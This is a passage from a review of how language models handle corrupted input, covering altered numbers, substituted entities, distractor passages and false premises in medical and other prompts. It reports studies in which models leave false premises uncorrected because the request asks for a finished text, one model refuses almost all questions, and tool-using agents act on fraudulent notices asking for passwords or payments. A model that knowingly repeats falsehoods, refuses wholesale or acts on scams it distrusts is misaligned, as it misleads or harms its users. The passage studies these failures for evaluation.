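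Whether this is a failure depends on the instructions. A claim that revenue was "#######" states no figure, so it is incomplete rather than false. The prompt didn't tell the models how to treat such claims or let them answer that a figure was missing. The low scores show that models fill gaps without being asked to, which would matter if a form's dose field were blank, but they are weak evidence of whether a model can compare two numbers.

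Negative numbers caused a similar error. The models often treated the minus sign as a typing mistake or a stray hyphen and ignored it. Here the sign reversed the meaning, although ignoring a stray character is the right response when noise has garbled the text. The probe has only 51 cases, so its ranking of models is rough. GPT-4o rejected 24 cases and GPT-5 rejected 17.

Newer models have the same two weaknesses. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, report that GPT-5.4 Pro rejected only 17% of masked claims and 39% of those with negative numbers, compared with 86% to 93% on the other four probes. Models have improved at ordinary comparisons but apparently still repair some claims they should reject.

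#### One example of each change

Aarnes and Setty then added six short examples to the prompt, one for each probe. One example pairs the claim that Saturn has 789 moons with evidence that it has 274 and the verdict "false". They tried this prompt on Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without reasoning.

| Model | Negative, before and after (%) | Masked, before and after (%) | Unaltered true claims, before and after (%) |
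|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.1 → 76.5 | 16.4 → 67.6 | 84.4 → 79.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 34.0 → 74.0 | 12.4 → 44.9 | 86.0 → 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.9 → 74.5 | 25.8 → 29.1 | 82.7 → 81.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 58.8 → 88.2 | 16.9 → 26.3 | 71.5 → 63.1 |

The examples helped a great deal with negative numbers in every setting, and with masking mainly in Qwen. They could also shorten the output. In one case, Qwen had looped for nearly 7,000 tokens over a claim of 34,000 veterans, repeating the evidence's figure of 23,000 nearly 200 times. With the examples in the prompt, it reached the right verdict in about 200 tokens.

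The prompt also made models more likely to reject true claims. Qwen with reasoning lost nearly 15 points on unaltered true claims. Without reasoning, its accuracy on correct ranges fell from 62% to 44%. All six examples in the prompt carry the verdict "false", so they encourage models to doubt claims as well as to check numbers carefully. Including some harmless changes with the verdict "true" might reduce this effect, but Aarnes and Setty didn't test that. The examples also match the test's six probes exactly, and users' mistakes will be less predictable.

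#### Agreement with the wording

A model can pass an ordinary fact-checking test by recognising that the claim and the evidence are about the same thing. Aarnes and Setty found strong evidence for this in their follow-up, which fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on unaltered claims alone. The tuned model accepted 96% of the unaltered true claims in the test but rejected only 6 to 13% of claims with altered figures, far fewer than before fine-tuning. Its training data contained no claims that matched the evidence in everything except a number, so training did not require it to compare the numbers.

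When the model was also trained on altered claims, those figures rose above 95%, but its skill was still narrow. Aarnes and Setty tested it on pairs in which the claim stayed the same and the figure in the evidence changed. The tuned model judged both members correctly in only 54% of pairs, compared with 84% for the untuned model. For example, it accepted evidence of "$24.9 million" as support for a claim of more than $25 million. It seems to have learned to check whether two numbers are close, which was enough for the claims it had trained on but not for one that sets a minimum.

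### New numbers in word problems

Changing the figures in a word problem tests whether a model can repeat a method with new values. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. In one of their examples, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, which makes 72. A language model first writes the solution as a formula, April + April / 2, and a program checks that this gives the known answer. The model then changes 48 friends to 30 and "half as many" to "a fifth as many". The program puts the new values into the formula to get the new answer, 30 + 30 / 5 = 36. The model then lists the phrases that have to change, and the program replaces only those.

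The last step is the easiest to get wrong, because a problem may mention the same quantity twice. If only the first "two people" is changed to "three people", the text no longer matches the new answer. Barker and colleagues therefore discarded every doubtful case, which left only 732 of the 1,885 GSM8K problems that the open model GPT-OSS-120B had solved. They kept far more from MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter and more regular problems.

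| Model | GSM8K, new numbers (%) | MAWPS, new numbers (%) | MultiArith, new numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 80.6 | 96.6 | 98.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.2 | 98.2 | 98.4 |

Barker and colleagues measure each drop from 100%, which gives GSM8K losses of 12.2 points for GPT-OSS, 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 25.8 for Gemma 4. That starting point is right only for GPT-OSS, because the test used problems it had already solved. GPT-OSS solved 1,885 of the 2,000 original GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 1,659 and Gemma 4 solved 1,627. Even if GPT-OSS solved every problem that the other two did, they would have started at 88% and 86% on its 1,885. If the 732 surviving problems are typical of that set, DeepSeek-R1 lost at most about 7 points and Gemma 4 at most about 12. The losses could be larger if the surviving problems are easier than the rest.

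The measured drop for GPT-OSS may also be too large, because the model was not run again on the original problems to check how many it had solved by luck. Barker and colleagues also warn that long answers could be cut off or hard for their program to read. Gemma 4's score on the original problems suggests that this happened, because it was only 81%, the same as the much smaller and older Gemma-2-9B scored in Sun and colleagues' test.

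A stronger commercial model lost very little accuracy in a simpler comparison. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a thousand pairs of problems from GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell 1.3 points, from 97.9% to 96.6%. With the changes, 18 of the 979 originally correct answers became wrong, an IER of 1.8%, and 5 wrong answers became correct. Having the model write a program to do the arithmetic didn't help, and 31 correct answers became wrong with that method. Many of the pairs are variants of the same few original problems, so one awkward problem can account for several failures. The program-writing method failed on nine of the eleven variants of one problem.

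#### Recall, or harder arithmetic?

A model that solves the original problem but fails the variant may have memorised the answer, or the new numbers may have made the problem harder, as when dividing by 2 becomes dividing by 7. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) similarly notes that changing numbers tests memorisation but also changes the mathematical constraints. These models can handle new figures when the problem is short, as their near-perfect scores on MAWPS and MultiArith show. Their trouble with GSM8K may come from relying on memorised answers, from longer chains of steps or from faults in the rewritten text.

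The wrong answers could help separate these causes. If a model answered 72 to the new version of Natalia's problem, the obvious explanation would be recall, while 35 would suggest an arithmetic error. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. A more direct remedy is to compare each variant with a newly written problem that has the same steps and equally awkward numbers.

### Why a wrong number is hard to detect

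A misspelled word is usually easy to notice, but a wrong number often isn't, as with the 250 mg tablet that became a 25 mg one. Almost any string of digits is a valid number, and a sentence that makes sense with one figure often makes sense with many others. If a teacher types 8 boxes instead of 6, the model answers 96, which is correct for 8 boxes but not for the 6 the teacher meant.

Some messages contain enough information to reveal the error. If the teacher also writes that there are 72 pencils in all, then 8 boxes of 12 can't be right, though the text doesn't show which of the three figures is wrong. Card numbers, unlike doses and prices, have a built-in check. The last digit depends on the others, so software can reject most mistyped numbers.

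A model may miss an error even when it could find it by recalculating. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted mistakes in partly worked solutions to mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 58% for Ministral 3B and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, but by 7% for GPT 5.2 and 3% for Qwen3-235B. Strong models can catch most errors that they can check from the text. For other errors, they need a second source, such as the evidence in NumPert or a patient's record, or the user has to notice the mistake. An answer that repeats the figures it used ("8 boxes of 12 make 96") at least gives the teacher a chance to do so.

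## Confusable entities and entities of the wrong type

Readers can sometimes spot a wrong name because names belong to types such as people, places and organisations, whereas a wrong number rarely looks wrong. Most readers would notice a sentence in which a country designed a bridge. "Type confusion" can refer to three different problems, only one of which involves a name of the wrong type. Suppose a passage states that Anna Berg designed the Harbour Bridge, and a user asks who designed it.

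| Noise | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor of the same type | The passage adds that Karl Holm designed the Harbour Tunnel | Anna Berg |
| Replacement of another type | The passage now reads "Norway designed the Harbour Bridge" | Say that the passage looks faulty |
| Wrong attribution | The user asks, "When did Karl Holm design the Harbour Bridge?" | Point out that Berg designed it |

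The distractor is added noise, like AntIF's type interference. The replacement and the wrong attribution are altering noise.

### Replacing a name in the passage

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common way to test replacements. The researchers took questions with supporting passages and used name-recognition software to find answers that were people, dates, numbers, organisations or places. A program then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with an answer to another question. In a passage about Saint Peter guarding the gates of heaven, for example, he was replaced with an entity of the same type, the fashion designer Mary Quant, and with one of a different type, the United Nations.

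Human graders found that 84% of the same-type replacements fitted the sentence grammatically, but only 16% of the wrong-type replacements did. The wrong-type test therefore partly measures how a model reacts to an ungrammatical sentence. Same-type replacements can be implausible too, because the types are broad. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a training dataset built with similar replacements, gives the example of a city outside the United States inserted into "born in [City], Illinois".

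Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, an older model that they had trained to answer questions from a passage. They used only questions that it had answered correctly from the original passage, and replaced the answer in the passage with another. The memorisation ratio is the share of the model's answers that match the original answer, excluding those that match neither the original nor the replacement. With replacements of the same type, the ratio was about 30% on questions from the training data. When a name replaced a date or a number, it was at least 83%.

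T5 was thus less likely to copy an implausible replacement only under some conditions. It copied more often when the original answer was a person, place or organisation. On questions whose answers had not appeared in training, the ratio was low for every combination of types, apparently because the model had no memorised answer to give instead.

Rejecting a nonsensical replacement didn't guarantee a right answer either. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 wrong-type cases in which the model gave neither the original answer nor the replacement, and in 65% of them it had made something up. In one of their examples of an invented answer, the altered passage claimed that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird". (It means "the crazy chicken".)

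Larger versions of T5 relied more on memory. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion). If that trend had continued, today's much larger models would hardly use the passage.

### Do current models resist input they don't believe?

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, found almost no such resistance in nine open models. They took facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, written as short database entries, and made counterfactual versions with other real entities of the same type and fictional versions with invented ones. The models turned each entry into ordinary sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language spoken in Germany. Another model, Kimi K3, scored how faithfully the sentences reported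 the entry on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives average scores for the 912 items that had all three versions.

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Counterfactual entries scored 0.049 points lower on average than factual ones, and even that penalty may come from the judge, Kimi K3. In a sample that people also scored, Kimi K3's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points on factual entries but only 0.16 on counterfactual ones. This 0.19-point difference is about four times the penalty, but it can't simply be subtracted because the sample contained more flawed texts than usual. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the penalty was 0.177 points, but that model's scores agreed with people's much less well.

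The models may have failed to identify the entries as false. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to sort entries into factual, fictional and counterfactual, the best model got 54% right and the small ones did little better than guessing. However, the large models' own classifications made very little difference to their scores, which were 4.92 on entries they had classed as counterfactual and 4.94 on those they had classed as factual.

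In one exception, an entry dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote the true date, 1620, although its instructions were to preserve every value exactly. A historian might welcome the correction, but it would be a problem for a program that relies on the model to report a database faithfully.

This study doesn't settle whether Longpre and colleagues' result still holds. All its replacements were of the same type or invented, so no person appeared where a place belonged. Its task also gave models less opportunity to rely on memory than answering questions would, since they only had to restate the text in front of them. *MemoReason* (2026) used 400 questions whose answers stayed the same when the names in the documents were changed. The changes lowered the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 58.3% to 54.5%. The reasoning version of the model fell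 from 74.5% to 73.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models a false statement about a country's capital, either alone or within a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The passage made every model more likely to give the false capital, with a median increase in probability of 0.19. Longpre and colleagues' method of replacing only a name may therefore underestimate how much a coherent document about the wrong entity influences models.

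### Questions that name the wrong entity

A user can also attach a fact to the wrong person or thing. *Mis-prompt* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models point out such errors without being asked to look for them. Its 14,696 faulty questions fall into four categories: language errors, missing information, factual errors and logical errors. These divide into 14 subcategories of about a thousand questions each, including entity errors.

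GPT-4o wrote the questions. For factual errors, it received false claims from a fact-checking dataset, with the evidence against them, and turned each claim into a question that assumed it was true. One question states that the San Jose Sharks scored the most points in their division in 2006–07 and asks how they did it, but the Anaheim Ducks scored more. GPT-4o also wrote questions directly, following a rule to change or confuse the subject. One asks which Shakespeare play ends with Frodo Baggins, a character in *The Lord of the Rings*, throwing a ring into a volcano. The category is somewhat loose, since one of the example entity errors in GPT-4o's instructions is about how many municipalities a Spanish district has.

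Zeng and colleagues mixed the faulty questions with an equal number of sound ones and reported F1 scores. F1 combines the share of errors that a model catches with the share of its flagged questions that are actually faulty. GPT-4o's detection score for entity errors was 77.7, its highest for any subcategory. If GPT-4o flagged no sound questions as faulty, all its scores for entity errors correspond exactly to whole numbers of questions out of 107, and its scores for spelling errors to whole numbers out of 93. The table gives these reconstructed counts.

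| GPT-4o's response | Entity errors (107) | Spelling errors (93) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that the question had an error | 68 | 1 |
| Identified the error correctly | 67 | 0 |
| Attempted a correction | 30 | 14 |
| Corrected the error accurately | 24 | 10 |

GPT-4o pointed out nearly two thirds of the entity errors but accurately corrected fewer than a quarter. Most of the corrections it attempted were right, so its main weakness was that it seldom attempted one. Without a correction, the user has to look up the right entity, such as the team that led the division if the Sharks did not.

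The very low scores on spelling errors mostly reflect good behaviour. Someone who asks "Whear can I find the histori" of Renaissance art wants directions to a source, and a model should give them without mentioning the spelling. *Mis-prompt* counts this as a failure to handle the error. GPT-4o's overall detection score of 43.5 therefore combines real failures with cases where the model was right not to mention the error, and the scores for entity errors are more useful.

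GPT-4o also judged the responses, including its own. When people judged the responses to a tenth of the test set, GPT-4o's overall detection score was only 21.7. The human and automatic scores for correct identification were much closer, at 38.9 and 43.8, so the judges seem to have disagreed mainly about whether a response said outright that the question was wrong. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to check the question before answering raised its automatic detection score to 82.2. Much of the problem with these 2024 models was apparently that they didn't look for errors unless told to.

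#### Which wrong names are most convincing

*Mis-prompt* doesn't separate obvious errors, such as Frodo in a Shakespeare play, from subtle ones. In *KG-FPQ*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) varied the wrong entity systematically. They took facts from a database, such as that John Lennon died in New York City, and replaced the correct entity. One replacement for New York City was Liverpool, which is also a city and has another connection to Lennon. A much less plausible one was the *Mona Lisa*. They asked yes-or-no questions ("Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?") and open ones ("Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?"), but only if the model had accepted the true fact.

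The table shows how often eight open models, on average, avoided the false premise in questions about the arts.

| Wrong entity | Yes-or-no questions (%) | Open questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same type, linked to the subject | 66 | 48 |
| Another type, linked to the subject | 81 | 48 |
| Same type, not linked | 75 | 53 |
| Another type, not linked | 86 | 55 |

On yes-or-no questions, a wrong type made the error much easier to reject. GPT-4 rejected 87.4% of the linked entities of the same type and 98.8% of the unlinked ones of another type. On open questions, the type hardly mattered, and the eight models accepted the false premise about half the time. This is because a yes-or-no question is about the incorrect fact itself, while an open question is about something else, such as a location within Liverpool, so the model can start answering without checking whether Liverpool is the right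 entity.

### Passages that resemble the right one

A distractor of the same type misleads a model with true statements, such as that Karl Holm designed the tunnel. The best recent evidence on such distractors comes from Lee and colleagues' tests of reasoning models. For questions about documents, they used the original benchmarks' hard negatives, passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer. Not all of these passages describe an entity of the same type, but they are the closest match to such distractors in the test. The table shows scores on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages.

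| Model | Clean (%) | Random documents (%) | Hard negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 |

Similar passages (hard negatives) lowered every model's score more than random documents did. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on clean input, and random documents barely changed it, but hard negatives lowered it by 50 points. These scores are lenient because they estimate the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

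Results on the other two document benchmarks were less consistent. On SealQA, which tests answers drawn from web searches, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 1.6 points with hard negatives. On MultihopRAG, another test with several documents, DeepSeek-R1 lost 29 points with random documents but only 7 with hard negatives.

Lee and colleagues' most striking figure, a drop of about 80% for the distilled Llama model, depends on their use of the harmonic mean to average its scores on 11 tasks. A single very low score can pull this mean down sharply, and the model scored 0.8% on one task with hard negatives. With the arithmetic mean, the drop would be about 45%.

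They also grouped distractors by their similarity to the question, as measured by a separate language model. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so the extra reasoning probably went into deciding whether the similar text was relevant.

#### Why the same type is hard

To answer "Who designed the Harbour Bridge?", a model has to look for a person, a design and a structure in the harbour. The sentence about Karl Holm fits all of these cues and is ruled out only because it says "Tunnel" instead of "Bridge". A model that matches the general meaning of a passage to the question therefore has little basis for choosing Berg over Holm. An added sentence about Norway's exports would fail to match several of the cues.

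The same difficulty arises with quiz questions that reveal their clues one by one. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model often found the right group of candidates early, such as the characters of one novel, but couldn't choose among them until a distinctive clue appeared. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), wrong entities of the same type accounted for 29.9% of errors in a test with misleading passages, second only to mistakes about negation.

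Several similar passages are worse than one. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, explain this with a simplified model of attention. Each passage gets a score for how well it matches the question, with some random variation. The right passage's score has a ceiling, but the highest score among the distractors tends to rise as their number grows. In simplified notation, their upper limit on accuracy is

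accuracy ≤ a + (1 − a) × qᴺ

Here *a* is the accuracy a model could reach without using the right passage, *q* is the chance that a given distractor scores too low to draw attention away from that passage, and *N* is the number of distractors that could compete with it. If *a* is zero and *q* is 0.99, the limit is 90% with 10 distractors and 37% with 100. Text that can't compete doesn't count towards *N*, so a few similar records can matter more than many pages of unrelated prose.

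Real models have many layers and attention components, and similar passages don't get independent scores, so the formula can't predict an actual error rate. But Ghaffari and colleagues found the expected pattern in experiments. When they hid a fact in text from a novel, along with distractors that gave other values in the same wording, GPT-4o found the fact less often as the text grew longer. When they compared three models at a fixed text length, distractors in the same format as the fact reduced accuracy the most.

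Filtering passages before the model reads them risks discarding the right one. By the same formula, cutting 100 competing distractors to 10 would raise the limit from 37% to 90%, but only to about 72% if the filter also discarded the right passage one time in five.

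## Rumours and false premises in the prompt

Rumours and false premises are incorrect, so a model with the right knowledge could detect them, whereas a true sentence about the wrong person can mislead a model because nothing in it is incorrect. The model should ignore a rumour beside an intact question, but it should normally correct a false premise, because the premise is part of the request.

A model may go along with a falsehood because it lacks the relevant knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't point out the error. More medical training might supply missing knowledge but would do little to make a model point out errors it can already recognise. AntIF's results can't distinguish between these two causes, and most of its rumours are labelled anyway.

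### False advice in hospital notes and Reddit posts

Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested whether models recognise false medical advice in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts. (A press release, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions nine models and over a million prompts, but University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, a repost of a Lancet commentary on the study, gives the larger figures.)

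*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* took its false claims from three collections. For the first, two doctors inserted one invented recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. The second contained 140 examples of misinformation that doctors chose from more than 760 social media posts. The third consisted of 300 invented patient cases. Under a neutral prompt, the model had to review a recommendation and indicate whether it contained anything medically incorrect.

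With that prompt, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims. *Medical False Statements* (Dennstädt) reports rates of 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit. The rate for the invented cases was also low. If it was about the same as Reddit's, roughly three fifths of the prompts must have used discharge notes for the average to be 32%. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of sources, and it would have been lower for the same models with a smaller share of discharge notes.

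Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes in DZRH News' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The 37-point gap between notes and Reddit seems to support him, but the two collections contain different claims, although Science-Based Medicine describes them as the same claims in two styles. The Reddit myths included rectal garlic and foods that supposedly work as well as prescription blood thinners. The notes contained blander advice, such as drinking cold milk to soothe a bleeding, inflamed oesophagus or avoiding citrus fruit before laboratory tests. Many websites debunk popular health myths, so a model's training data probably includes the refutations. It is much less likely to include a refutation of a recommendation that two doctors invented for a study. Putting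 the cold-milk advice in a Reddit post would show how much the source matters.

The study's other prompts keep the claim the same and present it with one of ten kinds of bad argument. The table shows the three kinds with the most notable results.

| How the prompt presents the claim | False claims accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| Neutral request to check it | 32 |
| A senior clinician endorses it | 35 |
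| Ignoring it could have serious consequences | 34 |
| Many people support it | about 12 |

A senior clinician's endorsement raised acceptance by only 3 points, much less than the gap between notes and Reddit. Saying that many people believed the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 points. Writers often say that many people believe something just before disputing it, so the phrase may have signalled that the claim was doubtful.

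Differences between models were much larger. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims and the small model Gemma-3-4B about 64%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged more than 45%, while those with more than 30 billion were typically below 25%. Models fine-tuned for medicine did worse than general-purpose ones. One of them, MediPhi, appeared to accept no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. When asked whether a text contained a logical fallacy, some other models found one in as many as 62% of the neutral prompts, so some of their correct rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault instead of medical knowledge.

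All these prompts asked the model to look for an error. When a user only asks for a summary of a discharge note, the model may repeat false advice that it would have caught if asked to check.

### A colleague's confident mistake

A prompt can also present a false claim as somebody's opinion. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, told eight models that other physicians had rejected an answer that was in fact correct. They used the 1,273 test questions from MedQA and harder questions from Medbullets, a medical education resource. The opinion was either definite (the physicians "ruled out" the answer) or hedged (it "might not be" right), and the prompt attributed it to either experienced or novice physicians. The prompt also called the model either a medical expert or a medical assistant.

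Definite wording did the most harm, followed by the physicians' experience. The model's own role mattered less, though calling it an expert made it somewhat more resistant. Wrong opinions did more harm on harder questions.

GPT-4o was the easiest of the eight models to mislead, but among the hardest in the Lancet study. The instructions probably explain the difference. Models in the Lancet study were asked whether a claim was correct, whereas Lim and colleagues reported the physicians' opinion and told the model to choose the correct answer "accordingly". That is close to an order to use the opinion, so a model that follows instructions well would be more likely to go wrong. The larger Claude and Gemini models were also easier to mislead than the smaller ones, which fits this explanation.

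Some small open models became more accurate when given the wrong opinions. *How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability*, a summary of the study's journal version, attributes this to anchoring, a tendency to choose whichever option the prompt mentions. A prompt saying that physicians had ruled out the right answer had to name that answer. The gains disappeared when the researchers removed this cue, so the models had been choosing the answer because it was named, despite the claim that it was wrong.

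Lim and colleagues also tested questions with facts removed. On MedQA, removing examination findings or test results lowered accuracy most, while removing personal details such as age and occupation had little effect. On Medbullets, the patient's account of the symptoms mattered most, followed by personal details. A model can use the other facts in a question to reject a wrong opinion, but it can't reconstruct a missing test result, so asking for it may be the right response.

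More reasoning offers some protection against wrong opinions in the prompt. In *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two medical models with 7 billion parameters questions that included a comment from another physician in favour of the most plausible wrong option. One model did best when its output limit was raised to 16 times the usual length, and the other when it revised its reasoning and then took a vote among several answers. With these methods, both models recovered roughly their normal accuracy on MedQA. A substantial gap remained on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions with ten options each, where the models were especially sensitive to whether the comment came from an expert.

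### Correcting a claim alone but not in a task

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models can leave a false claim uncorrected even when they have the knowledge to correct it. The study began with 300 requests that contain a false premise. One was for the key features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", but the car reached customers in 2012. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the requests, and the researchers reviewed each one.

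Every model first received the request on its own, then up to ten longer versions that added details about who was asking and why ("I'm a grad student"), the format and length of the answer, and its scope ("no disclaimers needed"). A language model judged the responses using a description of the error. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date of the Tesla launch when given only the request, but it wrote about the features introduced in 2008 when the user wanted the text for a literature review, in formal prose and limited to what the prompt outlined.

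Chen and colleagues call this correction suppression. Their suppression rate is the share of premises that a model corrects in the short request but treats as fact in at least one of the longer versions. The last column of the table, from a separate experiment, shows how often the models treated the premise as fact when a prompt combined all the added details.

| Model | Corrected in the short request (%) | Suppression rate over up to ten versions (%) | Treated as fact with all details combined (%) |
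|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3 | 89.6 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 82.9 | 58.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0 | 81.2 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3 | 47.4 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0 | 46.0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 31.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7 | 19.3 | 4.3 |

(The paper gives the 4.3% for "Qwen3.5", which is presumably the Plus version.)

The suppression rate is based on the worst of up to ten attempts, so it overstates how often a single request goes wrong. If a model has a 4% chance of accepting a premise on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 34% chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰) of accepting it at least once in ten, which is close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's suppression rate of 31%. The last column is a better guide to a single request, and the problem is still serious by that measure. Four models treated 30 to 60% of the premises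 as fact, compared with 5% or less when the same premises appeared without the details.

Information about the user alone raised acceptance of false premises by only 0.4 points on average across six models. An implicit instruction about scope raised it by 10.1 points and a length limit by 8.9. Lack of space doesn't explain the effect of the length limit, because Gemini treated more premises as fact with a limit of 3,000 words (40%) than with a limit of 50 words (29%) or no limit (15%). A word limit may instead signal that the user wants a finished text without discussion.

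Some instructions went well beyond a routine request. Gemini's acceptance rate rose from 29% to 84% when the prompt included "no need to verify the basics" and to 97% when it asked for the premise as fact, without caveats. A model can't follow that last instruction and also correct the user, though someone about to put a false date in a thesis would probably still want to know. When the prompt also told the models to ignore their safety guidelines, acceptance fell to 75% for Gemini and 38% for GPT-5.1, apparently because wording that resembles an attack makes refusals more likely.

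#### Evidence from inside the model

Chen and colleagues also looked for signs that a model still detects an error it doesn't correct. They used 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected in a short request but accepted in a longer one. The model's activations at the words of the false claim were almost identical in the two versions. The claim was also about as improbable under the model in both, with a correlation of 0.96. They conclude that the model detects the error either way and suppresses the correction later, when it selects a response.

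These measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. These models process text from left to right, so text after a claim cannot change the activations at the claim. In the example prompts, the instructions about format and scope come after the claim, so the activations would have been similar even if the model had never detected an error. The comparison also needs true versions of the same claims, since a claim can be improbable for reasons other than being false. Better evidence of knowledge is that the model corrected these premises when the prompt left out the extra instructions.

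An intervention on the model supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues calculated the average difference between the activations for the short and long requests and added it to the model's activations as it wrote. Qwen3.5-9B then corrected 58.2% of the false premises, up from none. In a separate comparison, a random change to the activations led it to correct only 10%, so most of the gain did not come from merely disturbing the activations.

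The method lowered accuracy on 233 MMLU-Pro questions from 77.6% to 61.0%. An alternative that strengthens the model's representation of the claim led to fewer corrections (32.8%) but did not lower that accuracy. Both methods require access to the model's activations. Any user could add an instruction to check facts, which led to a correction rate of 20.5% on Qwen3.5-9B but no improvement on Llama-3.1-8B.

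### Acting on a notice the model distrusts

A model's silence matters more when it can send messages or make payments. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices from fictional organisations and a genuine counterpart for each. Of the false notices, 79 asked for passwords, other credentials or payments, and 117 concerned logistics, such as a changed schedule or location. The model rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked it to act on the notice, and it had simulated tools for doing so.

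The table gives the percentage of notices on which each model acted. The warning told the model to expect misleading content. In every column of figures except the first, the model rated the notice before acting.

| Model | False, no rating | False | False, rated 3 or lower | False, with warning | Genuine | Genuine, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 75 | 63 | 53 | 96 | 78 |
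| Gemma-2-9B | 91 | 83 | 73 | 79 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97 | 72 | 67 | 52 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48 | 29 | 27 | 7 | 89 | 48 |

Four of the models acted on most of the notices they had rated as untrustworthy. Asking for a rating still made them safer. Without that request, they acted on false notices more often, by an average of 15 percentage points. A test that always asks for a rating first will therefore underestimate the risk in ordinary use, where nobody asks for one.

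Acting on a notice despite giving it a low rating can be reasonable. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every false notice about credentials or payments, but acted on 48% of those about logistics, which it had given an average rating of 1.7. It had no way to check a changed schedule, and the user had directly asked for the action. The test also counts an action as harmful even if the model warned the user about it.

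The user's request affected harmful actions more than signs of fraud did. When the user merely forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, but correct actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the average credibility rating by about one point but harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

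The warning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3-14B, and longer messages with examples of misinformation worked no better. But the warning also made some models reject genuine notices. Without it, Gemini's rate of acting on genuine notices was 60 points higher than its rate on false ones, and with it the gap fell to 41 points. Gemini's harmful actions therefore fell largely because it acted less often on notices of both kinds. The warning was more selective in Gemma-2-27B, where the rate of acting fell by 20 points on false notices and 7 on genuine ones.

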